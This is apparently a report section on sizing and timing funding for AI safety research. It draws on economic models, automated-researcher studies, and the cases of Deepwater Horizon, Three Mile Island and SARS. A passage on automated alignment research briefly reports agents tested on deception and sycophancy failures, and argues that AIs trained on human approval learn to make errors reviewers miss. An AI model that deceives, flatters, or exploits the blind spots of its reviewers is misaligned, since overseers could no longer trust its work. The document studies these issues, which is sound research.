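Responsiveness changes as spending grows, so Jones also solves a fuller model. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk from a danger that arrives after ten years. Half of that risk would remain however much anyone spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, which removes 1 – 0.5^1.58, or two-thirds, of the removable risk and leaves the total at 0.67%. The answer is much larger than 1.8% because responsiveness at that level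 of spending is 0.275, compared with 0.01 in the shortcut.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending (share of GDP per year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
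| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

More effective research can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove four-fifths of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the baseline, because it takes less money to remove most of that risk.

Jones also solved the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said no exact figure is possible but suggested spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310bn a year.

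The zeros come from runs in which the risk is tiny or research does little about it. In this model the first dollar is the most productive, so if it buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, no amount is worth spending. By Jones's approximation, this happens when the following product is below 1:

share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × worth of removing all of it, in years of GDP

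In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%, and to 0.6 if research is a fifth as effective, so the best budget in either case is zero.

The 10 in that product looks like a mistake. By Jones's own figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Yet in the baseline, society spends nearly 1.6 years' GDP to remove two-thirds of it, which is worth about 0.4. The model appears to use ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but to compare the value of life with only one year's consumption. If both cover ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best spending against a 1% risk is zero. The best spending would also fall to zero in most of the simulated runs. The 15.8% becomes the best spending for a 10% risk, and the best for a 5% risk is 8.3%.

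The size of the risk therefore matters even more than Jones suggests. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those figures still arrives at a budget close to his. Anyone who thinks the risk is 1% needs another reason to spend, and a good one is that the model probably underestimates the value of early spending. It assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more productive than the hundredth billion, which seems unlikely in a field where some topics have had almost no papers. The 1.8% shortcut doesn't make that assumption, and spread over ten years it still gives about 0.18% of GDP a year, or $56bn for the United States.

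### A price for removing the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to have safe AI instead of risky AI. If there is a 1% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes control and another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, people would give up at least 10% of consumption. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, they would give up 87.5%, assuming that AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and people discount the future at 3% a year.

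Growiec and Prettner answer a different question from Jones, so their result is not the support for Jones that it seems to be. They calculate the most that people would pay to eliminate the risk, assuming that paying works. A patient might give half their savings for a certain cure, but wouldn't necessarily be right to spend that much on a treatment that seldom helps. Their model doesn't include research, so it can't be used to work out how much research to fund.

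They also value life highly. Their results imply that a year of life at today's living standards is worth nearly 11 times a year's consumption. Jones's equivalent figure is 4.5 times, which is 180 years of consumption divided by the 40 years a typical American has left. But they assumed a low aversion to risk, and with a more realistic one, people would give up almost everything.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests colossally. Their evidence on actual spending is out of date, since it includes an estimate of $50m for 2020, but their conclusion still holds with newer figures, because even $1.85bn is only about 0.002% of world GDP.

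### One third of research, or 0.05% of capital spending

Other proposals base the amount on what AI companies already spend, rather than on the value of life. The best known came in October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than a dozen other academics called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. Bengio argued that this was needed because AI was advancing much faster than the precautions against it, Insurance Journal reported. The version published in *Science* in 2024 estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

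That is an argument for a large increase, and it would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. The fraction reflects a view that safety should be one of the main things an AI laboratory does. It also covers more than alignment, since "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy. In Gan's reference case, capability research uses 50% of compute and safety research 5%, so safety has one-eleventh of the research total. Raising that share to a third without enlarging the total would bring safety research to about 18% of all compute and cut capability research by about 13 percentage points.

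A budget set as a fraction also needs a base that grows with the company. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superhuman AI over the next four years. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, 20% of its compute today is only 5% of its compute a year later.

At the other end of the scale, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common assessment fund. For companies with capital spending of $19bn to $100bn, that is about $10m to $50m each. They checked the amount against what large American companies pay their auditors, so it is a price for a known kind of work. But that work is testing finished models, so the fund would pay for very little research into making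 them safer.

A developer with research spending of $30bn and capital spending of $100bn would spend $10bn under the one-third rule and $50m under the 0.05% rule. The first amount is 200 times the second, but a company could reasonably follow both proposals.

### What a dollar of research buys

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones's slides list this as an open question, and every result above depends on a guess about it. At best, funders can work backwards and calculate how much risk a budget would have to remove to be worth its cost.

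If each life is valued at $10m, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400tn. A budget of $2bn, a little more than donors expect to give in 2026, is then worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by about six in ten million. A budget of $310bn would have to lower it by about one in 11,000, every year. Today's research plausibly achieves the smaller reduction. The larger one is about 150 times as great, and a funder who proposes to spend that much should say which projects would achieve it.

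When the stakes are this large, almost any project passes this test if its backers claim a tiny effect, and no experiment could detect a change of six in ten million. The calculation can therefore justify having a budget, but to choose projects, funders have to rely on things they can observe, such as whether a new testing method catches faults that earlier ones missed.

### Can the field absorb more money?

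Research needs scientists, managers and people who can judge proposals, and money cannot produce them quickly. Some evidence in Manifund's bulletin suggests that they are scarce. The OpenAI Foundation, which has pledged $25bn to causes that include AI resilience, publicly names three staff members for that work. Coefficient Giving is calling for people to found new safety organisations, and offers $200,000 to $2m to those just starting and $20m or more to those ready to expand. It would probably not need to advertise if it had enough good organisations to choose from.

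Small projects seem to be short of money instead. The grant programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications when it gave away $1m in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the money covered 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14m to $28m in its main 2026 round but recommended $63m. Its evaluators may have found more good projects than they expected, or the increase may only reflect the arrival of a second large donor.

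Funders can also give large sums quickly to existing organisations. One Coefficient grant in July 2026 was for $160m. Some research spending requires few extra people because it buys compute. The chip company Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250m over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Coefficient's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, so the field can evidently take in money fast, though it is hard to know yet how effective the new spending is. It is much less plausible that the field could absorb $310bn soon. Even if spending doubled every year from $1.85bn, it would take more than seven years to reach that amount. For the next few years, the supply of good projects is more likely to limit useful spending than anything in Jones's formula.

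### Sizing a sector programme

Funders should base the size of a sector programme on the losses that AI causes in that sector. None of these figures sets a hospital's or a bank's contribution. Jones's shares of GDP are for a single catastrophe that would kill everyone, so the benefit of preventing it doesn't depend on which sector someone works in. If research on that risk deserves 1% of GDP, it doesn't follow that a hospital should pay 1% of its revenue to study diagnostic tools.

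The reasoning is the same as in Shavell's model of accidents. Let *B* be the yearly research budget and *L*(*B*) the yearly losses that remain. The best budget minimises *B* + *L*(*B*), so the last dollar of research should prevent exactly one dollar of loss: –*L*′(*B*) = 1. Multiplying both sides by *B* and rearranging gives

*B* = responsiveness of losses to spending × remaining losses

This is Jones's rule on a smaller scale. If 1% more spending cuts losses by 0.1%, the budget should be a tenth of the losses that remain.

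Suppose a country's hospitals use AI triage tools on 20 million patients a year, and the tools seriously harm one in 100,000, or 200 patients a year. Valuing the average harm at $1m gives an expected loss of $200m a year. A panel of clinicians and engineers then estimates what different budgets would achieve.

| Yearly budget | Loss prevented | Extra cost of this step | Extra loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
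| $5m | $20m | $5m | $20m |
| $10m | $32m | $5m | $12m |
| $20m | $44m | $10m | $12m |
| $40m | $50m | $20m | $6m |

The best of these budgets is $20m, or $1 per patient triaged. Spending another $20m would save only $6m more, although the $40m programme as a whole still saves more than it costs.

The estimate has to allow for how many hospitals will use the results. If only half of them do, each budget increase saves half as much. Going from $10m to $20m then costs an extra $10m but saves only $6m, so the best budget falls to $10m. The chance that the research fails lowers the expected savings in the same way. A rule that makes hospitals adopt proven methods raises the expected savings, so it can justify a larger research budget.

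The panel should count only harm that the AI tools add, so it should exclude mistakes that a nurse would have made anyway. It should also exclude faults that only the model's developer can fix. Developers' payments for general research are meant to cover those, so counting them here would charge for them twice. But the panel should include harm to patients who never sue, even though that harm does not appear in any hospital's accounts.

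Past claims are a poor guide to expected losses when the worst losses are rare. Suppose faulty credit models cost a country's banks and borrowers $150m in an ordinary year. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-100 chance that a model many banks share will fail everywhere at once and cost $10bn. The expected loss is then $150m + $100m = $250m a year, but most years' records would show only the $150m. If the chance of a shared failure is instead one in 1,000, the expected loss is $160m. With a responsiveness of 0.1, the budget should be roughly $16m to $25m a year. A regulator could set a levy within that range and revise it as evidence comes in, whereas a range from zero to 30% of GDP is too wide to use.

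## Deciding when to spend: the case for early money and the case for waiting

A regulator that has settled on $20m a year for research into hospital triage tools still has to decide when to start. It can raise the money before any serious accident or loss (funding before harm) or only in response to one (funding after harm).

Research is slow, which is one reason to start early. A study of how a triage tool treats a new group of patients has to recruit hospitals, collect records and follow the patients long enough to see who fell ill. A larger budget shortens only some of those steps. Early findings also protect every system that hospitals deploy afterwards, which is why doing safety research early was better in Gan's model of compute. Some harms are also permanent, so research done afterwards comes too late for the people harmed.

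The case for waiting is mainly that researchers will know better what to study. After an accident, they can use the logs to see which of many possible failures matters instead of guessing. Stronger models may also make research cheaper, and results from today's systems may not apply to the systems that replace them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months after researchers get access to a new kind of system, because until then they can study only its forerunners. Bostrom is writing about AI far more capable than people, but a triage tool can't be tested before it is built either.

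### Collingridge and Shavell

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A research levy on carmakers at the time would probably have funded studies of how to reduce dust.

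This dilemma is milder for research than for regulation. An early rule against some design may be mistaken and still be hard to repeal. Early research on the right problem reveals the harm sooner, and if the problem turns out to be the wrong one, little is lost beyond the budget. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, and redirecting a research budget is much easier than rebuilding a country's roads.

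In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and they cost nothing to run until somebody is hurt. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell concluded that using both is usually best.

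The same tests help decide when to fund research. A lender whose credit model misjudges borrowers loses its own money and can look for the cause in its own records, so funding research after the harm may work tolerably well there. If a triage tool wrongly sends a patient home, the patient may never learn that software was involved, and without a complaint, nothing may prompt anyone to fund research. Companies' better knowledge of the risk is also a weaker reason to wait here than in Shavell's comparison, because research is most needed where the companies don't understand the risk either.

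Damages go to victims and don't fund research, and a company that has just lost a large lawsuit may have little money left for a research programme. A plan to fund research after harm therefore needs a funder that can still pay after the accident.

### A ten-year example

Suppose a research programme costs $100m and takes three years. If it studies the right problem, it then saves $100m a year until the end of a ten-year horizon. Without discounting,

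expected net gain = chance of studying the right problem × $100m × years of savings – $100m

A programme that starts now leaves seven years of savings, worth $700m. If it has a 50% chance of studying the right problem, its expected net benefit is 0.5 × $700m – $100m = $250m. If the funder instead waits for an accident, which happens at the end of year four and raises the chance to 90%, the programme finishes at the end of year seven. That leaves three years of savings, worth $300m, and an expected net benefit of 0.9 × $300m – $100m = $170m.

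Research after the accident is much better targeted, but waiting for it means losing four years of savings. Starting now is better unless the early programme has less than a 270/700 chance, or about 39%, of being right.

This comparison favours waiting in one respect, because it assumes that an informative accident will happen. If there is only an even chance of one, and the funder does nothing without it, waiting is worth $85m. But waiting is worth more if the accident comes early. If it came at the end of year one, the later programme would net $440m. With these numbers, waiting is better if the accident comes within about three years, so a funder who expects an informative accident that does little damage next year may be right to wait.

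The 39% threshold also assumes that the funder can pay for only one programme. If the funder can pay for two, it can start now and, if it studies the wrong problem, try again after the accident with a 90% chance of studying the right one. The second attempt is worth $170m and is needed half the time, so it adds $85m to the $250m expected from the first, for a net total of $335m. Starting now is then better than waiting as long as the first attempt has more than about a 19% chance of being right.

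### When nobody can undo the accident

So far the accident has caused only the yearly losses that the research is meant to stop. Suppose it also causes a one-off loss that the right research would have prevented and that no later research can recover. The table again covers a single programme and compares each choice with doing no research.

| One-off loss | Net gain from starting now | Net gain from waiting | Chance of being right above which starting now is better |
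|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250m | $170m | 39% |
| $1bn | $750m | $170m | 16% |
| $10bn | $5,250m | $170m | 2.5% |

With $10bn at stake, it is worth starting a programme early even if it will almost certainly study the wrong problem. In the extreme case, the accident destroys what the research was meant to protect, so the later programme is worth nothing and the choice is between early research and none.

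The table assumes the accident is certain to happen. If the $10bn accident has a one-in-100 chance of happening, its expected cost is $100m, and preventing it half the time adds only $50m to the value of starting now. A funder who argues for early spending by citing an irreversible disaster therefore still needs to estimate how likely that disaster is.

When to fund research depends on how much of the total harm would happen before anyone could respond. If one hospital tries a faulty triage tool, the others can learn from the first injuries, but if 500 hospitals adopt it in the same month, most of the harm may happen before anyone understands what went wrong. Funding research before harm occurs is therefore most valuable for faults in models that many organisations share, and for faults that stay hidden until a tool is in wide use.

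### Which work to do first

Some kinds of work lose more from delay than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) tried to sort work on dangers that could end or permanently damage human civilisation on this basis.

Ord's main reason for delay is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help against it. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that AI developers have taken a different path or would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of research done later.

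Work that sets the direction of a field is better done early, because the sooner a misdirected field changes course, the less effort it wastes. People benefit from training for longer if they get it sooner. Recruitment compounds, and Ord suggested that one early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. He was least certain about research in which each step depends on the one before. Such research has to start some years before the deadline, but he could not tell how many. He advised spending the following decade mostly on direction, training and growth, and leaving most direct research for later, except for early studies that would show whether a risk was credible or draw scientists into the field.

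Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that nobody knows when the danger will come. If it comes late, many other people will have had time to work on it. If it comes soon, only the people working now can help, and because so few of them will have done anything, each extra bit of work counts for more. He compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at its arriving "later" (in 20 to 70 years):

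value of soon work / value of later work = relative likelihood × relative aim × relative crowding

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each term. By the median guesses, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, work done today was 1.5 times as well aimed at the early scenario as at the late one, and the later problem would end up with 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. In a second version, work done today also attracts more work in future, and the ratio falls to about 0.66. Cotton-Barratt thought the true ratio was between the two. Each term is based on five to eight guesses from one institute, and swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the answer.

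Ord relied on survey estimates that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. More than half of Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period has now passed, and the triage tools, credit models and robotaxis that sector research would study already exist. Nearsightedness is therefore a poor reason to delay research on them. It is still a fair objection to detailed work on the systems of 2035, for which Ord's advice to build up people and general skills first is more convincing.

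### Five percent a year or thirty-five

Donors with a large sum must decide how much of their capital to spend each year and how much to invest for later. Two models produce very different spending rates.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4bn in the main case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending make society better prepared, with diminishing returns. The probability that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first as preparedness increases, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive and chooses the spending schedule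 that makes success most likely.

Their results for 2022 to 2030, as average shares of capital per year, are roughly as follows.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

One analysis concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%. The recommended rates for research alone are about half as high, because the rest of the money would go on influence.

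The bottom row shows that if the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, a funder with too little money to reach the steep part of the curve does better to save until it can. This doesn't work if AGI is close, because the funder has no time to save.

Cook and Corlouer also tested an alarm that sounds shortly before AGI arrives and leaves the funder time for last-minute spending. An alarm that allowed the funder to spend a tenth of its money over six months raised the value of the best schedule by 36%. In their model it also increased early spending, though one might expect it to favour saving.

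In the forum essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year. The funder in this model also invests what it doesn't spend and faces an unknown deadline, but it decides how much to spend only once a decade. If the median date for AGI is around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median date is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade. If it is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

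Much of the gap probably comes from how the models value leftover money. In the essay's model, the funder benefits from whatever remains once AGI has arrived safely, so spending on research competes with keeping the money. In an earlier draft, the funder sought only to minimise the chance of extinction. That funder spent much faster, and under some conditions spent everything at once. Cook and Corlouer's funder likewise cares only about whether AGI goes well.

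For a levy, the right assumption depends on who holds the money. Before the government collects it, a hospital can use it to treat patients, so collecting it before the research needs it leaves less for treatment in the meantime. Once the law has reserved it for research, it has no other use, and a large reserve is hard to justify unless better projects are on the way. Both models also support spending faster if the danger is likely to come sooner, which matters for any scheme.

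### When later research is worth more

Cook and Corlouer hold the returns to research fixed over time, which leaves out one of the main arguments for waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lets research become more productive as AI improves. The scenario is again the 18-month takeoff period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A regulator can order one 12-month pause and must choose when it begins. During the pause, the developer moves its capability-research compute into safety research.

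Gan shows that a later pause leaves less total danger than an earlier one if and only if

extra protection after the later date > protection lost between the two dates + extra danger during the pause itself

The last term arises because a developer that pauses later already has a more capable system in use, which remains dangerous throughout the pause. The term can be negative if safety knowledge has grown faster than the danger.

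Two things could make the left side large enough. Research may be more productive when researchers can study stronger models and get help from them. Knowledge may also lose value as models change, so that the earliest findings have lost the most value by the time they are needed. Gan tests both effects in the takeoff scenario.

| Research productivity by the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Chance of catastrophe, best start |
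|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. Tripling productivity is not enough by itself, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows if it doesn't fade. This finding comes from only four cases, and a much larger rise in productivity might be enough on its own.

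Waiting too long is also a bigger mistake than starting too early. If both conditions hold, starting at once raises the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points compared with waiting. If neither holds, waiting until month 9.2 raises it by about 9 points, from 15% to 24% by Gan's formula. A regulator who thinks the two cases equally likely should start early.

The scenario concerns a pause in AI development, so it does not show when a grant programme should start, but the condition is still a useful test of any proposal to delay research. Someone who wants to wait should be able to explain why later research will be better and why early results will not last.

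### Saving the money until AI can do the research

AI that does the research itself is the best candidate for a large rise in productivity. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an AI researcher at roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At prices like these, a funder might reasonably question paying people now.

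In one experiment, AI agents worked on ten known failures of AI models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept improving their scores on standard safety tests. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

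Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a similar result on a different problem, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. Success is measured by how much of the gap is closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

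Both problems came with a score that the agents could try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. When reviews criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and carried on. More money would not have helped, since both runs ended with over half of the model budget unspent.

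*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

These results could soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up the company's research, though unevenly. AI may well handle open questions too within a few years.

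Even then, somebody has to check the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of judgments that people are systematically bad at, such as whether a good test result means that a model is safe to deploy. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers don't notice. An error in alignment research may come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system, whereas in physics a later experiment would usually expose it. The worry is smaller for sector research, because a hospital can compare a tool's advice with what later happened to its patients.

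In the ten-year example, suppose that by the end of year four AI can do half of the programme's work at 4/150 of the price, cutting the total cost from $100m to about $51m. With a 90% chance of studying the right problem, waiting would then net $219m, still less than the $250m from starting at once. Speed matters more than price here, since waiting would net about $399m if AI also cut the programme from three years to one.

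But a funder who starts now can use the same AI for a second attempt if the first one fails. That plan nets $250m plus half of $399m, or about $449m. Cheap, fast AI research is a good reason to keep some money back for a second attempt, but not to skip the first unless it is very unlikely to succeed.

The tests also give some evidence on whether early findings last. Chen and colleagues found that their best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained. Anthropic tried its agents' best method on a production model and found no statistically significant improvement. A funder can't assume that a technique will still work on a new system, so money spent on techniques alone is at greater risk of losing its value over time.

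Tests and records should last longer, and AI researchers will need them. The agents did well where people had already built good tests. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them. Early money can pay for those evaluations, for people who know how to check AI-generated research, and for records of what happened to patients and borrowers after an AI system made a recommendation. Even a much better AI could not analyse these outcomes later if nobody had recorded them.

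### Starting small, with triggers for expansion

Staged funding combines an early start with some of the benefits of waiting. A funder starts with a small programme and decides in advance which events will lead it to expand the programme.

Suppose the funder in the ten-year example first spends $10m and one year finding out which problem to study, and this raises the chance of being right from 50% to 70%. The main programme then starts a year late and leaves six years of savings. If the funder can make a second attempt after the accident when the first attempt fails, this plan nets $361m, compared with $335m for starting the full programme immediately. The preliminary year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right above about 64%.

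A sector programme can set its triggers from the same estimates it uses to set its budget. In the earlier hospital example, AI tools triaged 20 million patients a year and the best of the budgets considered was $20m. If the losses that research prevents rise in proportion to the number of patients, each larger budget becomes worthwhile once the tools triage a certain number of patients a year.

| Patients triaged by AI each year | Yearly research budget |
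|---|---|
| 5 million | $5m |
| 8.3 million | $10m |
| 16.7 million | $20m |
| 66.7 million | $40m |

A regulator that waited for these numbers would still be late, because use keeps growing while the research is done. If the research takes three years and use doubles every year, a tool with 2.1 million patients today will have 16.7 million when the results arrive. The $20m budget should therefore start at 2.1 million patients, and at a lower number for tools that spread faster.

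The amount of use is a good trigger for more funding because hospitals can count it and can't easily hide it. Error reports are a better measure of danger, but a hospital may stop reporting errors if each report raises its bill. A scheme can reduce this problem by spreading the extra cost over the whole industry. For any harm that would be widespread or permanent, near misses and failed safety tests are better triggers than accidents, because a fund that expands only after a catastrophe expands too late to prevent it. Some older industries did wait for a disaster before they paid. The first stage of funding should also be larger for these harms, because there may be no warning.

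Bostrom models a decision of the same form, about when to launch a very powerful AI system whose risk is unknown. The people in charge test the system as they improve it. The tests are crude and can usually distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, responding to the results works better than fixing a launch date in advance, because the people in charge can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures. The gain is small in Bostrom's examples, and it depends on whether they will act on the results.

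That is a reason to write the larger budget into law together with its trigger. If a legislature has to vote again after the trigger is met, the industry gets another chance to argue for delay. The trigger also needs a default in case nobody can measure it, which is a real possibility if Kinniment and colleagues are right about AI's research abilities. For instance, the law could enlarge the programme on a fixed date unless the regulator publishes evidence that the risk is still low. It could likewise shrink the programme if two successive reviews found that hospitals were not using its results.

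## What happened in industries that paid before or after a disaster

The ten-year example assumed that a funder who waits for an accident will then start a research programme at once and pay for it until it finishes. The responses to an oil spill, a nuclear accident and an epidemic suggest that starting is easier than continuing. Each disaster led to new funding within a year, but the funding shrank where it depended on public budgets. It lasted where somebody had promised it for years ahead or where companies had their own reasons to keep paying.

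### BP's $500m after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed from a BP well into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Five weeks after the explosion, BP promised up to $500m over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects. This became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI). *From Disaster to Understanding* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) traces the initiative to a phone call from BP's chief scientist to Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation. BP paid the first $45m in June, while the well was still leaking, so that scientists could start collecting samples.

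The rest took longer to organise. BP and its partners did not sign the agreement that governed the programme until December 2011, more than 19 months after the explosion. A board of scientists, chaired by Colwell, chose the projects without BP's involvement.

GoMRI's final accounts show $413.1m for research, $50.8m for administration and $36.1m for archiving data and informing the public. The researchers published 2,150 journal articles. *Summary of Findings and Research Recommendations* (Wilson, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) describes better models of how currents carry oil. It also reports that sunlight breaks down much more floating oil than scientists had believed, and that more oil than expected sinks to the seabed in clumps of organic particles. One immediately practical finding was that officials' attempt during the spill to push oil away from coastal wetlands by diverting river water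 had failed and had damaged the ecosystem.

None of this would have stopped the explosion, because GoMRI did not study how to prevent a blowout. BP had set up the programme to study the spill's effects, and its five research themes were where oil goes, how it breaks down, what it does to wildlife, how to clean it up and how it affects people's health. An accident can show researchers what to study, which is one argument for waiting, but it can also direct the money to visible damage. A fund that hospitals set up after a triage tool made an error could likewise end up paying for better care of the injured patients and not for research on the tool.

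Starting late also left gaps in the evidence. Scientists had done only limited research on earlier spills in the Gulf, even though one off Mexico in the late 1970s had released 3.4 million barrels. When more than 200 researchers met in Louisiana in June 2010, they listed baseline studies among the most urgent tasks, since nobody can measure what oil has done to a marsh without knowing what the marsh was like before. Hospitals need the same kind of baseline before they adopt a triage tool.

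The United States had made a similar mistake before the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in 1989. According to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, a national facility for oil-spill research closed just before the accident, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 reopened it. In 1986, Congress had also created a trust fund for responding to spills, but it gave the fund the authority it needed only after the disaster prompted the 1990 Act, which requires oil companies to pay into the fund.

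### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electricity companies started planning a joint safety body within weeks and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the meltdown, according to industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. In March 1980 INPO had a budget of $11m for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from the companies (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980, transcript of a public meeting with INPO's leaders).

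The companies paid, though probably not out of profits alone. President Carter had urged the state agencies that set electricity prices to let companies promptly recover their safety spending from customers.

INPO mainly inspects plants and improves training. Its teams compare each plant with best practice elsewhere and help weaker operators catch up. It is therefore an example of how an industry can pay for shared safety work, but not evidence of what research achieves. The government paid for much of the research. By fiscal year 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety research budget was about $108m, according to the National Academies.

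In the ten-firm problem, every company would rather let the others pay. Nuclear operators had several reasons to contribute. William Lee, INPO's chairman, told the commission that they now understood their "interdependence", because an accident at one plant could threaten the future of them all. INPO also planned to make its certification a condition of insurance against the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident, so an operator that stayed out would have lost its cover. The industry also wanted to head off stricter rules, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, and the commission was then hiring 146 inspectors.

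Those reasons have outlasted the shock of the accident. GetHoldings' *Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a directory entry, lists INPO's annual revenue as about $118m, more than twice its first budget after adjusting for inflation. It is harder to establish whether INPO made plants safer, because regulation tightened at the same time. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who speaks for INPO, calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" but gives the companies most of the credit.

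The arrangement may be weakening. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. A startup that stays out free rides on the industry's safety record. AI has many more startups than nuclear power, so a voluntary body for AI would probably face this problem from the start.

### Coronavirus research after SARS

US taxpayers funded more research on SARS, a lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, within months of the outbreak. SARS had killed 811 people by July 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bright Outlook for SARS Research Funding*, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was already inviting grant applications. One NIH institute raised its SARS funding from at most $5m a year to $51m in 2003, according to Quartz's *How US science funding could have prepared us for Covid-19*.

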